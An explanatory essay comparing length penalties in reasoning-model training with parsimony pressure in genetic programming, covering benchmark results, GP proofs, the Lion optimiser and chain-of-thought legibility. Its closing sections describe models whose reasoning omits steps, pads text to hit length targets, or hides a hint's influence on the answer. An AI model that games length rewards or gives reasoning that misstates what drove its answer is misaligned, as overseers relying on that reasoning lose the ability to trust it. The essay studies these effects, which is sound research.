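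The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores for the long and short versions:

| Test | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 94.6% |
| AIME | 77.5% | 60.8% |

The short version was far better than other models that answered briefly at the time, which was the company's point. Compared with its own long version, it scored slightly lower on MATH-500 and much lower on the AIME, where the 16.7-point drop is equivalent to five of the year's 30 questions. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the second round of reinforcement learning cut tokens by about 20% on the AIME and 10% on MATH-500. It isn't clear that these savings refer to the same two versions as the scores, so they can't be used to calculate how much accuracy was lost per token saved.

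The four methods differed in final length as well as score. A method that cuts less will usually look more accurate, so ranking them would require comparing versions of equal length.

*DLER* also tests merging. After the Nemotron model lost accuracy, Liu and colleagues tried averaging its weights with those of the original model. This either recovered little accuracy or made responses much longer. They then kept only the largest 25% of weight changes, scaled them by 0.7 and added them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on the AIME, against 66.4% for the original, and its average response over five tests was 46% shorter. The merge needed no further training, but the recovery in accuracy is as uncertain as the loss, because both are close to the sampling noise.

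A second phase of training can also shorten responses without penalising length. An abstract on DAIR.AI's page *Reinforcement Learning · Training* describes a brief extra stage on a small set of problems that the model can solve. It reports much shorter responses with the same or better accuracy. The proposed explanation is that wrong answers make a model more verbose, so training on many unsolvable problems lengthens its responses. This can happen with GRPO because its usual loss divides by response length, which weakens the per-token training signal against long wrong answers. If the model can solve most of the problems, it gives fewer wrong answers and this effect is smaller.

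These results make second-phase compression look promising, but they don't show that it is better than an early penalty. None of these studies compared, at equal length and compute, two copies of a model trained with the same penalty, one from the beginning and the other only later.

### Training on shortened traces

Distillation from shortened traces has a clearer record, with small losses on easy questions and larger ones on questions that need exact calculation. Xie and colleagues compared models trained on TokenSkip's pruned traces with models that reason in full:

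| Model and test | Full reasoning | TokenSkip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MultiArith | 100% (41 tokens) | 99.4% (20 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 82.2% (85 tokens) | 74.3% (45 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Hard | 50.2% (117 tokens) | 39.2% (76 tokens) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 100% (195 tokens) | 99.4% (101 tokens) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.3% (309 tokens) | 83.8% (172 tokens) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 54.7% (393 tokens) | 46.9% (262 tokens) |

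The GSM8K losses of seven or eight points are much larger than the 0.4 points that TokenSkip's developers reported for a 14-billion-parameter model at a similar rate of compression. Larger models may be better at filling in what compression removes. Xie and colleagues were also testing TokenSkip as a competitor to their own method. But TokenSkip did better than their method on GSM-Hard with both models, so they don't seem to have set it up to do badly.

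Another of their experiments shows that it matters which words are replaced. Their system replaces short stretches of text with single vectors. When it replaced random stretches, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Hard fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When it left all the numbers as text, accuracy was 51.8%. The difference is less dramatic than it looks, because keeping the numbers as text also preserved about 80% of the length on that test, compared with about 30% for random stretches. Still, missing digits are harder to reconstruct in arithmetic than words such as "therefore".

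Cutting whole passages may be safer than cutting words. *Correct, Concise and Complete* describes a method that fine-tunes a model on selected or reformatted traces, then applies reinforcement learning with a penalty only on tokens written after the first correct answer. The model therefore has no incentive to skip the reasoning that leads to that answer. Responses from Qwen3-8B became 28% shorter, with a loss of 1.6 points of accuracy, and those from Qwen3-32B became 40% shorter, with a loss of 2.5 points. Accuracy may have fallen because the penalty depends on the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when it responds, so a model that learns to stop early will sometimes stop at a wrong answer that another check would have caught. Because the method includes a length penalty, its results are not evidence for distillation alone.

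*DLER*'s main comparison, on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, also includes both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. VeriThinker, which fine-tunes the model to judge whether a solution needs more checking, shortened the average response by 29% and lowered the AIME score from 55.4% to 51.3%. DLER's length limit shortened it by 69% without losing accuracy. The length limit clearly did better on this model, but VeriThinker trains on judgements of solutions, so the result is little evidence about training on shortened traces.

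### Averages and the hardest questions

An average over several tests can hide most of the damage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the group-based penalty cost Qwen3-4B 9.1 points on average. On GSM8K it lost 2.7 points, and on the 2024 AIME it lost 18.1. The same thing happened with methods that have little else in common:

| Model and method | Compared with | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
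| Kimi k1.5, short version | Long version | MATH-500: −1.6 | AIME: −16.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, group-based penalty | GRPO alone | GSM8K: −2.7 | AIME 2024: −18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, group-based penalty | GRPO alone | GSM8K: −1.3 | AIME 2024: −11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, group-based penalty | GRPO alone | GSM8K: −1.1 | AIME 2024: −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, TokenSkip | Full reasoning | MultiArith: −0.6 | GSM-Hard: −11.1 |
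| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DLER | Model before training | MATH: +0.6 | AIME 2024: +0.2 |

Early penalties, late compression and distillation can all look almost harmless to accuracy on an easy test like GSM8K, where a model that writes far more than it needs can lose most of its reasoning and still answer correctly. Accuracy losses vary much more on harder tests, where the DeepSeek model again lost relatively little.

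Counting in percentage points can mislead in the other direction. The small Llama model lost nearly half of its correct answers on GSM-Hard and about a seventh on MultiArith. In percentage points, the GSM-Hard loss looks smaller (7.2 versus 13.9) because the model started at only 15.3% on that benchmark.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorts questions by how often the model gets them right, a more direct measure of difficulty than the benchmark they come from. After training with a reward for short responses, Qwen3-1.7B tended to improve on questions with a success rate between 25% and 50%. Its accuracy fell slightly on the easiest questions (above 75%) and hardly changed on the hardest (25% or below).

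This only appears to conflict with the AIME results, because "hard" has two meanings here. A model has little accuracy to lose on questions it almost never solves. Shortening does the most harm on questions that a model can solve only with long reasoning, and a success rate alone doesn't identify these. Before the penalty, Qwen3-4B was solving about 62% of its attempts at the 2024 AIME, with more than 8,000 tokens per response.

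Part of the pattern in *To Think or Not to Think* could also be chance. If the success rates used for sorting come from the same responses as the baseline, some questions will be in a low group because of bad luck and will score higher when measured again, while some in the top group will score lower. Measuring the baseline again with fresh responses would separate this effect from a real gain.

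## What does early pressure do to the search itself?

A preference for short candidates affects which ones the search goes on to improve, so the search can pass over a candidate early on that would have led to a better solution. Final accuracy doesn't show when this has happened. The preference can also help, because short candidates take less time to test. Proofs about simplified forms of genetic programming show that preferring shorter programs can make the search fail on one problem and is needed for it to succeed on another. The evidence for language models is more limited, but it includes an experiment that applied the same penalty to an early and a late version of a model.

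### Code that might be useful later

In the earlier program (+ 4 (* 0 (+ x 9))), mutations can rewrite the branch (+ x 9) without affecting fitness as long as the 0 stays in place. If a later mutation changes the 0 to 1, the branch takes effect and the program returns x + 13. Had a simplifier already reduced the program to 4, the search would have to build that sum from scratch. The argument for neutral changes is that they let a population drift among equally fit programs until one is a single step from an improvement.

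The weakness in the argument is that selection does not act on a branch while it is switched off, so its contents are largely due to chance. Most such branches will be harmful or have no effect when a mutation turns them on.

O'Neill and Ryan nevertheless see neutral changes as one advantage of grammatical evolution, a form of GP that stores each program as a string of numbers and uses a grammar to translate the string into code. Different strings can produce the same program, so some mutations don't change the program. O'Neill and Ryan compare this to DNA, where the same thing happens, but an analogy can't show how much these mutations help a search.

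Haynes (1998), in *Collective adaptation*, studied a different kind of surplus, second copies of working code. His test problem was to find cliques, groups of points in a network that all connect to one another. He found that duplicating useful segments inside a candidate gave the search a back-up, because a mutation can alter one copy while the other keeps the candidate's fitness up. A simplifier would delete the second copy, because the result is the same without it.

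Dabhi and Chaudhary report a related warning from practitioners that simplifying programs during a run can lead to premature convergence, in which the population becomes nearly uniform before it has found a good solution. They give no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, since two trees that differ only in their ineffective code become identical once a simplifier removes it. Losing that difference matters only if the code would eventually have become useful.

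### A proof that preferring short programs can trap a search

Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) proved in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* that the loss can be total on +c-Majority, a problem they designed for the purpose. The trees in this problem have labelled leaves and compute nothing, and only the number of each label matters. Each of the n variables has a positive and a negative label, and counts as expressed if the tree has at least c more of its positive labels than of its negative ones. Fitness is the number of expressed variables.

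The search keeps a single tree. At each step it inserts, deletes or replaces one random leaf, and it accepts the new tree unless fitness falls. Lexicographic parsimony also rejects a new tree that is larger but has the same fitness.

Suppose there are three variables, c is 2 and the tree has two leaves, both labelled x₁. Its fitness is 1. To express x₂, the tree needs two x₂ leaves. The first one adds a leaf but no fitness, so the search rejects it every time. A search that ignored size could accept the first x₂ and then gain a point from the second.

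Kötzing and colleagues' theorem covers any c above 1 and any starting tree with fewer than n leaves. With probability 1, the search never reaches the best tree, however long it runs. One way to see why is to follow this quantity:

number of leaves − number of expressed variables

The search accepts an extra leaf only if the tree then expresses one more variable, so the number of leaves minus the number of expressed variables stays the same. An accepted deletion lowers this difference, and an accepted replacement can't raise it. The difference therefore never exceeds its starting value, which is below n. The best tree needs at least c leaves for each of the n variables, so its difference is at least cn − n. If c is 2 or more, that is at least n, so the search can't reach the best tree.

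Larger mutations help only a little. With 100 variables there are 200 labels, so the chance that two random insertions both add the label needed for the last variable is 1 in 40,000.

Lexicographic parsimony is about the mildest size pressure there is. Weakening a penalty does not help in this problem because the first of the two leaves adds no fitness to offset even the smallest penalty. However, the theorem depends on a search that keeps one tree and never accepts a worse one. In an ordinary GP population, a surplus leaf counts against a tree only when it meets an equally fit, smaller tree in the same tournament, so the tree may survive long enough to gain the second leaf. The advantage of ignoring size is also less certain than the harm from penalising it. Kötzing and colleagues have strong experimental evidence, but no proof, that a search that ignores size solves +c-Majority efficiently.

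### How concatenation crossover gets out

The same paper describes a way to avoid this problem while keeping the preference for shorter trees. The system creates a population of random trees and runs the single-tree search on each one long enough to remove nearly all the useless leaves. It then applies the concatenation crossover, joining each tree to a randomly chosen partner under a new root, and runs the search again on the result. If the new tree is at least as fit as the first parent, it replaces that parent.

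After the stripping, a tree contains only positive labels, and only for the variables it expresses. Joining a tree that expresses x₁ to one that expresses x₂ therefore produces a tree that expresses both. Neither tree had to pass through a stage where a leaf added nothing to its fitness. Kötzing and colleagues proved that, with a large enough population, this method very probably finds the best tree in a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than n.

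The initial population has to be large enough for every variable to be expressed in at least one tree. With c = 2 and as many leaves as variables, a random tree expresses about 6% of the variables. The chance that a given variable is missing from all of 150 such trees is about 1 in 10,000, so with 100 variables there is roughly a 1% chance that at least one is missing. Crossover in this proof only combines pieces that were already in the initial population by chance, and real GP crossover is much more likely to break up the pieces it moves.

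### When ignoring size makes the search fail

Another problem in the paper, 2/3-SuperMajority, reverses the result. A variable counts as expressed if at least two thirds of its labels are positive, and larger majorities earn a bonus. With no negative labels, one positive label scores 1.5, two score 1.75 and three score 1.875. An extra positive label for an expressed variable always raises fitness, so the tree keeps growing.

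A preference for shorter trees still allows that growth, because fitness comes first, but it stops labels from accumulating on variables that the tree has not yet expressed. Without it, the search accepts positive and negative labels for those variables about equally often, because neither kind affects fitness. The chance that at least two thirds of the labels are positive then falls as they accumulate, from 50% with three random labels to 5% with 30 and below one in 100 million with 300. Kötzing and colleagues proved that a search that ignores size will almost certainly leave a fixed share of the variables permanently unexpressed, while one that prefers shorter trees will almost certainly express them all.

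The table also includes 2/3-Majority, which has the same threshold but no bonus:

| Problem | One tree, shorter preferred | One tree, size ignored | Concatenation crossover, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| +c-Majority | Fails from a small start | Succeeds in experiments | Succeeds |
| 2/3-Majority | Succeeds | Succeeds in experiments, but more slowly | Succeeds |
| 2/3-SuperMajority | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

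The same kind of neutral insertion is the only way to make progress in +c-Majority and causes failure in 2/3-SuperMajority. Kötzing and colleagues designed both problems to show these effects, so the table doesn't show which is more common in practice. It does rule out any general claim that neutral growth helps a search, or that it hinders one.

### What surplus length costs per hour

Those proofs count steps, but each step takes more computation when programs are large. Lissovoi and Oliveto point out that bloat also wastes mutations on dead code, and Dabhi and Chaudhary add that large programs take up more memory.

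The slower steps and the wasted mutations compound. Suppose a tree is k times as large as its working part, the system runs every node, and mutations pick nodes at random. Each test then takes k times as long, and only one mutation in k changes working code, so the search tests k² times fewer such changes per hour. In Banzhaf and Bakurov's runs, the trees were two to three times the size of their working parts, which would mean a four- to ninefold reduction. This is an upper estimate, because some systems skip code that can't matter, and a mutation in code that has no effect now may prove useful later.

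Gagné and colleagues' tie-breaking rule cut computation on the breast cancer data by 78%, so the same amount of computation could run about four and a half times as many generations. A run without size pressure has to find considerably better programs per generation to make up for that.

Long rollouts similarly use up compute in reinforcement learning, because the model generates them token by token. Ten million tokens are enough for 1,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens or 5,000 rollouts of 2,000. Trainers therefore cap the length even when they don't want to penalise it. In *DeepCompress*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) capped responses at 10,000 tokens to keep training efficient, and they acknowledge that this may have kept their models from exploring longer solutions. But generating more, shorter rollouts helps only if some of them reach the right answer. If the model can't yet solve a question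 briefly, it may learn less from 5,000 short failures than from a few long successes.

### The same penalty at an early and a late checkpoint

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) explain how a model's responses can grow longer because it is learning. Their main task is parity, where the answer is the product of a string of bits, each +1 or −1. Some training examples give only the answer, while others work it out by multiplying in one bit at a time. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, soon learns to copy the step-by-step working but can't learn in any reasonable time to give the answer directly, so its short responses are guesses.

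Suppose a model writes the full working 10% of the time, always correctly, and otherwise guesses, with a 50% chance of being right. The full working then appears in 10 of every 55 correct responses, so if the model trains only on its correct responses, it will write the working 18% of the time. The share rises to 31% after a second round and 47% after a third round. Once the share exceeds one-third, a model that always picks its most likely next token writes the working every time, and its accuracy jumps from chance to 100%. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model and saw the same pattern in transformers. Although the reward doesn't depend on length, responses grow because the long ones are more often right.

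To test a length penalty, they used 15 bits and added examples of a third kind, which skip every other step. Full working takes 15 tokens, the partial version takes eight and a bare answer takes one. The full and partial versions each made up 10% of the examples. The model learned the full version first and the partial one much later. Tsilivis and colleagues then began reinforcement learning from two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, one after 5,000 steps of training on examples and the other after 50,000. They ran it both without a penalty and with this reward:

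reward = correct − 0.4 × length / 15

Training without a length penalty produced accurate models from both the early and the late checkpoint. The model from the early checkpoint almost always wrote full workings, while the model from the late checkpoint used both full and partial workings. When the penalty was added, training from the late checkpoint produced an accurate, brief model, but training from the early checkpoint failed.

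Tsilivis and colleagues explain that the early model had not yet learned the partial version, so it had no shorter method to switch to. The average rewards suggest why it didn't simply keep to the long one:

| Response | Chance of being right | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Partial working, once learned | 100% | 1.00 | 0.79 |
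| Partial working, not yet learned | 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Bare answer | 50% | 0.50 | 0.47 |

If the early model's full workings were reliable, they still earned the highest average reward under the penalty, but their lead over guessing had shrunk from 0.50 to 0.13. The reward for a single guess varies by a full point depending on luck, and the model wrote out its full working in only about one response in ten, so noise probably hid this small advantage during training. This failure differs from that of the small Llama model, where the reward itself favoured short, wrong answers.

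This is the most direct evidence that the timing of a length penalty matters, because the penalty was identical and the early checkpoint could learn without it. But it comes from one small network, one artificial task and one penalty strength. With a weaker penalty, the early checkpoint might well have succeeded.

The two checkpoints also differ in how long the model had trained on examples, which is separate from its time in reinforcement learning. The late model knew a shorter method because it had seen examples of one. If the trainers had let the early checkpoint learn to solve the task without a penalty and only then penalised length, it might still have had no shorter method to use, because it already wrote full workings almost exclusively. The experiment supports waiting to penalise length until a model has a short method that works, but it doesn't show that a first phase of unpenalised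 reinforcement learning will supply one.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a general-purpose model, on school arithmetic without a length penalty. When only 1% of its examples contained any working, reinforcement learning usually made responses longer and more accurate, and runs whose responses stayed the same length stalled at a lower accuracy. But when none of the examples contained working, two runs succeeded without their responses getting longer. Responses often get longer as a model learns, but a model that already has the relevant skill from earlier training may not need the extra length.

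### What a length penalty does to entropy

Liang and colleagues looked more directly at exploration. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus a smaller term based on the response's length relative to others in its group. This term favoured short responses in one version and long responses in another. Favouring long responses raised policy entropy during training, while favouring short ones kept it low and steady.

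Their own method, DeepCompress, rewards shorter or longer answers depending on difficulty. If the model answers a question correctly more often than its recent average over all questions, shorter correct answers earn more; if it does worse, longer correct answers earn more. The running average starts at 100% and moves only 1% of the way towards the latest accuracy at each step, so early on nearly every question counts as hard and the reward favours length. Entropy rose at first and then levelled off, while average response length rose and then fell.

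On questions that the untrained model had failed to solve, the results were:

| Training | Average tokens | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 7,180 | 11.4% |
| Length penalty | 2,520 | 9.9% |
| Length bonus | 13,575 | 11.9% |
| DeepCompress | 5,942 | 13.8% |

The penalised model had low entropy and the lowest score, which fits the idea that a penalty limits exploration. But more entropy did not reliably mean a better model. The model trained with the bonus scored two points higher than the penalised one but used more than five times as many tokens. DeepCompress beat the bonus model on these questions with less than half the tokens, although the bonus model had the highest average over the ordinary test sets.

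Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, whatever the token is for. A model that is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore" has the same entropy as one that is equally likely to try algebra or geometry, but only the second choice affects how the model tries to solve the problem. Counting distinct trees overstates diversity in genetic programming for much the same reason. A bonus for length may also encourage hesitation and rewording, which would raise entropy without adding new approaches.

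### What pass@k adds

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. It reflects the purpose of exploration more closely than pass@1 does, because reinforcement learning needs at least one success in a group before it can reinforce anything. Liang and colleagues took two finished models, sampled 8,192 responses to each problem and sorted them into 16 bins by length. Pass@1 fell as responses got longer, while pass@32 generally rose. For the larger model on the 2025 AIME, they report that this rise appeared only with more attempts, such as 64.

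Both trends can hold at once. Suppose short responses solve an easy question 90% of the time and never solve a hard one, while long responses solve them 60% and 5% of the time. Average pass@1 is 45% for short responses and 32.5% for long ones. With 32 attempts, both kinds are almost certain to solve the easy question, but only long responses can solve the hard one, with a probability of about 81%. Average pass@32 is then about 50% for short responses and 90% for long ones.

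Liang and colleagues conclude that constantly rewarding brevity may limit which problems a model can learn to solve, but their data show only how long and short responses differ within one model. All the responses came from models that had finished training without a length penalty, so the comparison doesn't show what a penalty does to a model's pass@k. They report no pass@k scores for the models they trained with a penalty or a bonus.

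Comparing equal numbers of attempts also favours long responses, because each one uses more tokens. At the average lengths in the table, 32 responses from the model with the length bonus use as many tokens as 172 from the penalised one. If a long response solves a hard question 5% of the time and a short one 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 81% for 32 long attempts and 82% for 172 short ones. The case for long responses is therefore strongest on questions that short responses almost never solve.

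### One model is not a population

In both fields, size pressure did least harm where good short pieces already existed. Concatenation crossover could combine small trees because every variable already appeared somewhere in the population by chance, and the late parity model could shorten its working because it had learned a shorter method. The early parity model and the single-tree search each needed something longer first. This is at least consistent with Luke and Panait's finding that fitness suffers once the pressure is strong enough.

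But the obstacles differ. In +c-Majority, adding the first of two leaves brings no reward, so any preference for smaller trees blocks it. In the parity task, writing out the full working brings a higher reward immediately, and the penalty only reduces that advantage, so the penalty's strength matters much more. Neutral change also has no close counterpart in GRPO. A GP system copies equally fit programs into the next generation, including their unused code. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from them, and the model writes its next response from scratch, without unused text from the last one.

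A GP population also keeps many programs at once, so a long program can go on breeding while most of the others shrink, and crossover can later combine it with one of them. Reinforcement learning usually updates a single model, in which an unusual approach survives only as a small probability. If the model takes that approach once in 1,000 responses, a group of 16 rollouts will include it about 1.6% of the time, and training can't reinforce an approach the model didn't sample. The approach never disappears, though, whereas a program lost from a GP population returns only if the search happens to rebuild it.

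Early pressure also puts the single model at a disadvantage because every update changes the weights it uses for all questions, whereas rejecting a long program in GP leaves the other programs unchanged. A penalty that is harmless on easy questions can therefore shorten the model's reasoning on hard ones, even if the penalty never applies to them directly.

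## Which remedy leaves a computation that people can read?

For evolved programs, simplifying after the run is the better way to get readable code. It removes code that does nothing, and the user can run the shorter program in place of the original. Parsimony pressure makes programs smaller on average, but any one of them may still be full of ineffective code. The choice is harder for reasoning models, because a length penalty can lead the model to leave steps out of the text, while editing the text afterwards gives readers neater reasoning than the model used.

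### Finding the part of a program that works

Someone reading (+ 4 (* 0 (+ x 9))) could easily think that the result depends on x. In a tree with hundreds of nodes, that kind of mistake is hard to avoid. Banzhaf and Bakurov therefore distinguish the evolved tree from its phenotype, the part that determines the output, and argue that only the phenotype needs explaining. They extract it as follows:

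1. Run the tree on the training cases and record the outputs of every branch.
2. List the pairs of branches whose outputs match to five decimal places.
3. Take the largest branch on the list and replace it with the smallest branch that matches it.
4. Repeat until no pairs are left.

If a large branch always returns the value of x, the method replaces the whole branch with x without first simplifying the code inside it. It can also match equivalent branches in distant parts of the tree. If one part contains x + x + x and another contains 3 * x, it replaces the longer version with the shorter one.

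Banzhaf and Bakurov call this exact simplification, but like the Push hill-climber's deletions, it is exact only on the training cases.

A phenotype can still be too large to read. In these runs the phenotypes also grew after the first few generations, though much more slowly than the full trees, and a phenotype one third the size of a very large tree may still be large. Parsimony pressure doesn't solve this either. On the credit data, Gagné and colleagues' penalised trees still averaged 142 nodes.

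Cutting a program further makes it shorter but not necessarily more informative. Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried approximate phenotypes, which treat the closest 2.5%, 5%, 10% or 20% of branch pairs as equal. In their example, one of the best programs from a dataset with seven input variables, the phenotype at 2.5% was the same as the exact one. At every higher setting it was a single node. Anyone can read a single node, but it was of little use for the task, and readers can learn almost nothing from it about how the evolved program made its predictions.

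### How an evolved program became the Lion optimiser

The clearest example of readable code from an evolutionary search is Lion, an optimiser (a rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training). In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved it from AdamW, a standard optimiser, by inserting, deleting or altering one statement at a time. They set no limit on the number of statements. They also allowed statements with no effect, because a large change to the program may need several of these in place first.

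Over five runs, an average of about 70% of a program's statements had no effect by the end of the search. An automatic trace could find these statements by following how each output depends on the inputs, without doing the actual arithmetic. The search used the same trace to skip them when it ran a program, so they added little computing time.

Removing them from the program that became Lion left 12 statements. Chen and colleagues then reduced these to six, and the justification for each change was different:

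| Change | Basis |
|---|---|
| Remove statements that cannot reach an output | Automatic trace |
| Remove a line that applies the function cosh | The next training step overwrites the result before using it |
| Remove two lines that limit and slightly distort the gradient | Quality did not drop without them |
| Replace three lines with the function "sign" | m / √(m²) is always +1 or −1 |
| Merge two stored values into one | Algebra, with rounded constants |

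The automatic trace presumably kept the cosh line because the program returns that line's result at the end of each step. Someone had to look at two consecutive steps to see that the line was useless. Only the third change in the table is based on a performance test, much like test-based deletion in GP.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020), which inspired the search for Lion, evolved whole machine-learning algorithms and cleaned up their code in a similar order. The researchers first used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to remove redundant instructions, such as one that filled a variable with random numbers. They then deleted or reordered other instructions and checked whether this made a difference.

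Apart from weight decay, a standard term that pulls weights towards zero, Lion comes down to two lines:

update = sign(0.1 · gradient + 0.9 · momentum)

new momentum = 0.01 · gradient + 0.99 · momentum

The gradient tells the optimiser how the error changes with each weight, and momentum is a running average of past gradients. This form makes several of Lion's properties easy to see. Lion moves every weight by the same amount at each step, because "sign" keeps only the direction. Its updates are larger overall than other optimisers' updates, so it needs a lower learning rate. It also stores only one running average, while AdamW stores two. Training one image model took at least 16 of Google's TPU chips with AdamW and eight with Lion.

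The evolved program was hard to read partly because of its length and partly because of a misleading variable name. AdamW uses v for an average of squared gradients, but the evolved program used v for an average of the gradients themselves. A reader who knew AdamW would probably have misunderstood it. Renaming the variable "momentum" fixed this without removing any code.

The readable program isn't quite the one that evolved, though. The 12-statement version mixes the gradient and the stored average twice, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109. Substituting one line into the other gives:

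−0.109 · g + 1.109 · (0.101 · g + 0.899 · v) ≈ 0.003 · g + 0.997 · v

Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which changed their product from 0.997 to 0.99. A gradient's influence on the average therefore halves in about 69 steps instead of about 230. The change matters to anyone who reads the two lines as a record of what the search found, but not to people who use Lion, because Chen and colleagues tested the published version thoroughly.

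Even a fully readable program leaves some questions open. Lion's code shows that it uses only the sign, but not why this should help a network do well on new data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sign adds noise, which discourages overfitting. As evidence, they cite an image model that had a higher training error with Lion than with AdamW but was about two percentage points more accurate on validation images.

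### A clear text can leave out the work

A reasoning text can be illegible, omit steps (a failure of coverage) or misstate what the answer depended on (a failure of faithfulness). These failures can occur separately. For example, a study of length budgets includes this question: in a 200-metre race, A finishes in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds, so how many metres ahead is A? B needs 25 seconds to finish, so B runs at 8 metres per second and has covered 144 metres when A finishes. A is therefore 56 metres ahead.

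A model trained to use 50 tokens wrote that the speeds and the time difference were known, then stated several times that the answer was 14 metres. The text is legible because every sentence is easy to understand, but its coverage is almost zero because it contains no calculation. It may even be faithful, if the model was guessing.

The example comes from *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, which set out to produce reasoning that was compressed, unreadable and still useful. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a target-length reward and expected a tight budget to push it towards a private shorthand. The attempt largely failed:

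- With budgets of 10 and 500 tokens mixed together, responses to the 10-token prompts still averaged about 270 tokens after 8,000 examples. Accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 88.8% for the longer budget. Some responses to the 500-token prompts invented a second problem to fill the space.
- With 50 tokens for every question and about 30,000 examples, the model mostly stopped doing useful work and adjusted its wording to hit the target exactly.
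- With a budget that shrank during training, responses ended at around 180 tokens and were generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

Strange text did appear in the same project, mainly when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. At a temperature of 1.5, a smaller model scattered meaningless symbols and foreign words through its solutions. The steps between them were still in plain English and were enough to reach the answer, so the nonsense seemed to play no part in the reasoning. The models were small and were solving school and competition mathematics problems. A larger model might be able to reason in a shorthand that these could not.

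Text that looks like nonsense can still help a model reach its answer, however. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mix random words and phrases into their reasoning and then give a clear final answer. Cutting the reasoning at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%. Some of that loss may come from legible steps that were cut too, but the result suggests that deleting whatever seems meaningless from a trace is risky. Illegible text was also more common on harder questions, where a reader most needs to follow the reasoning.

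### What 200 steps of length-penalised training removed

Anwar and colleagues measured coverage and legibility while they compressed GPT-OSS-120B with the all-correct gate. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored each reasoning text from 0 to 4 on both qualities. A 4 means complete coverage or, for legibility, that a person could understand all of the text without help. The combined score is the geometric mean:

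score = √(legibility × coverage)

A text rated 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage scores 2 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 2.5. The formula limits how much clarity can make up for missing steps.

Scores fell on all three test sets, and so did accuracy:

| Test | Score before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
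| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 | 78.6% | 75.5% |

The score drops most on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and least on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Anwar and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a 19-point loss on the AIME.

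The later cuts seem to have done more damage per token. In a separate test on GPQA questions, the median reasoning text fell from 681 tokens to 315 after 100 training steps and 230 after 200. The first 100 steps cut the median by 366 tokens and lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by 0.18, while the next 100 cut it by only 85 tokens and lowered the score by another 0.14. We would expect this if the model dropped repetition first and necessary reasoning later.

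A low coverage score may mean that the model worked through a step without writing it down, or that it skipped the step. If it skipped the step, the text is an accurate record of poor reasoning. The fall in accuracy suggests that the model skipped at least some steps.

Anwar and colleagues then tried to restore the lost information with a second round of training. For each question, the model writes several reasoning texts and answers. The reward compares how probable an answer is after its own reasoning text with its average probability after all the texts in the group:

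reward = log(probability with its own text / average probability over the group's texts)

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 90% after its own text and 10% after each of three others. The average across all four is 30%, so the reward is log(90/30), or about 1.1. For a longer answer, the reward is this logarithm divided by the number of tokens in the answer. If the texts contain nothing relevant to the answer, the probabilities are all equal and the reward is zero. The training concentrates on the least informative texts, and a separate constraint discourages the model from changing what it answers after a given text.

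Starting from the 200-step model, this training recovered 56.3% of the loss in GPQA-Diamond score and kept 80.2% of the token savings. It recovered 42.4% and kept 82.2% on MMLU-Pro, and recovered 23.6% and kept 72.5% on the AIME.

Stopping the compression earlier would have achieved much of the same benefit. Judging by the median lengths above, the 100-step model kept about 81% of the token savings, and its score was 44% of the way back from the 200-step low to the starting value. The extra training therefore recovered about 12 percentage points more of the loss than stopping early would have, or 0.04 on the four-point scale. The comparison is approximate because the median lengths come from a different set of prompts.

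The paper's scores are also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, a comparison of two versions of the recovery training gives the recovered model 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond, below the 3.480 it started from. A separate round of scoring might explain this, but 56.3% is best treated as a rough estimate until someone reconciles the figures.

### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

Whether a length penalty makes reasoning less faithful depends on how researchers define faithfulness. The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model then switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning text mentions the hint's influence.

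Arora and Zanette reported that faithfulness fell as their length penalty got stronger. They searched the text for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted as faithful. In early 2026, two researchers repeated the test in a two-week project with a stricter definition, using a language model to judge whether the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer. A text passes the keyword test but fails the stricter one if it mentions that the professor prefers C, states that the problem must be solved independently, and then gives C as the answer.

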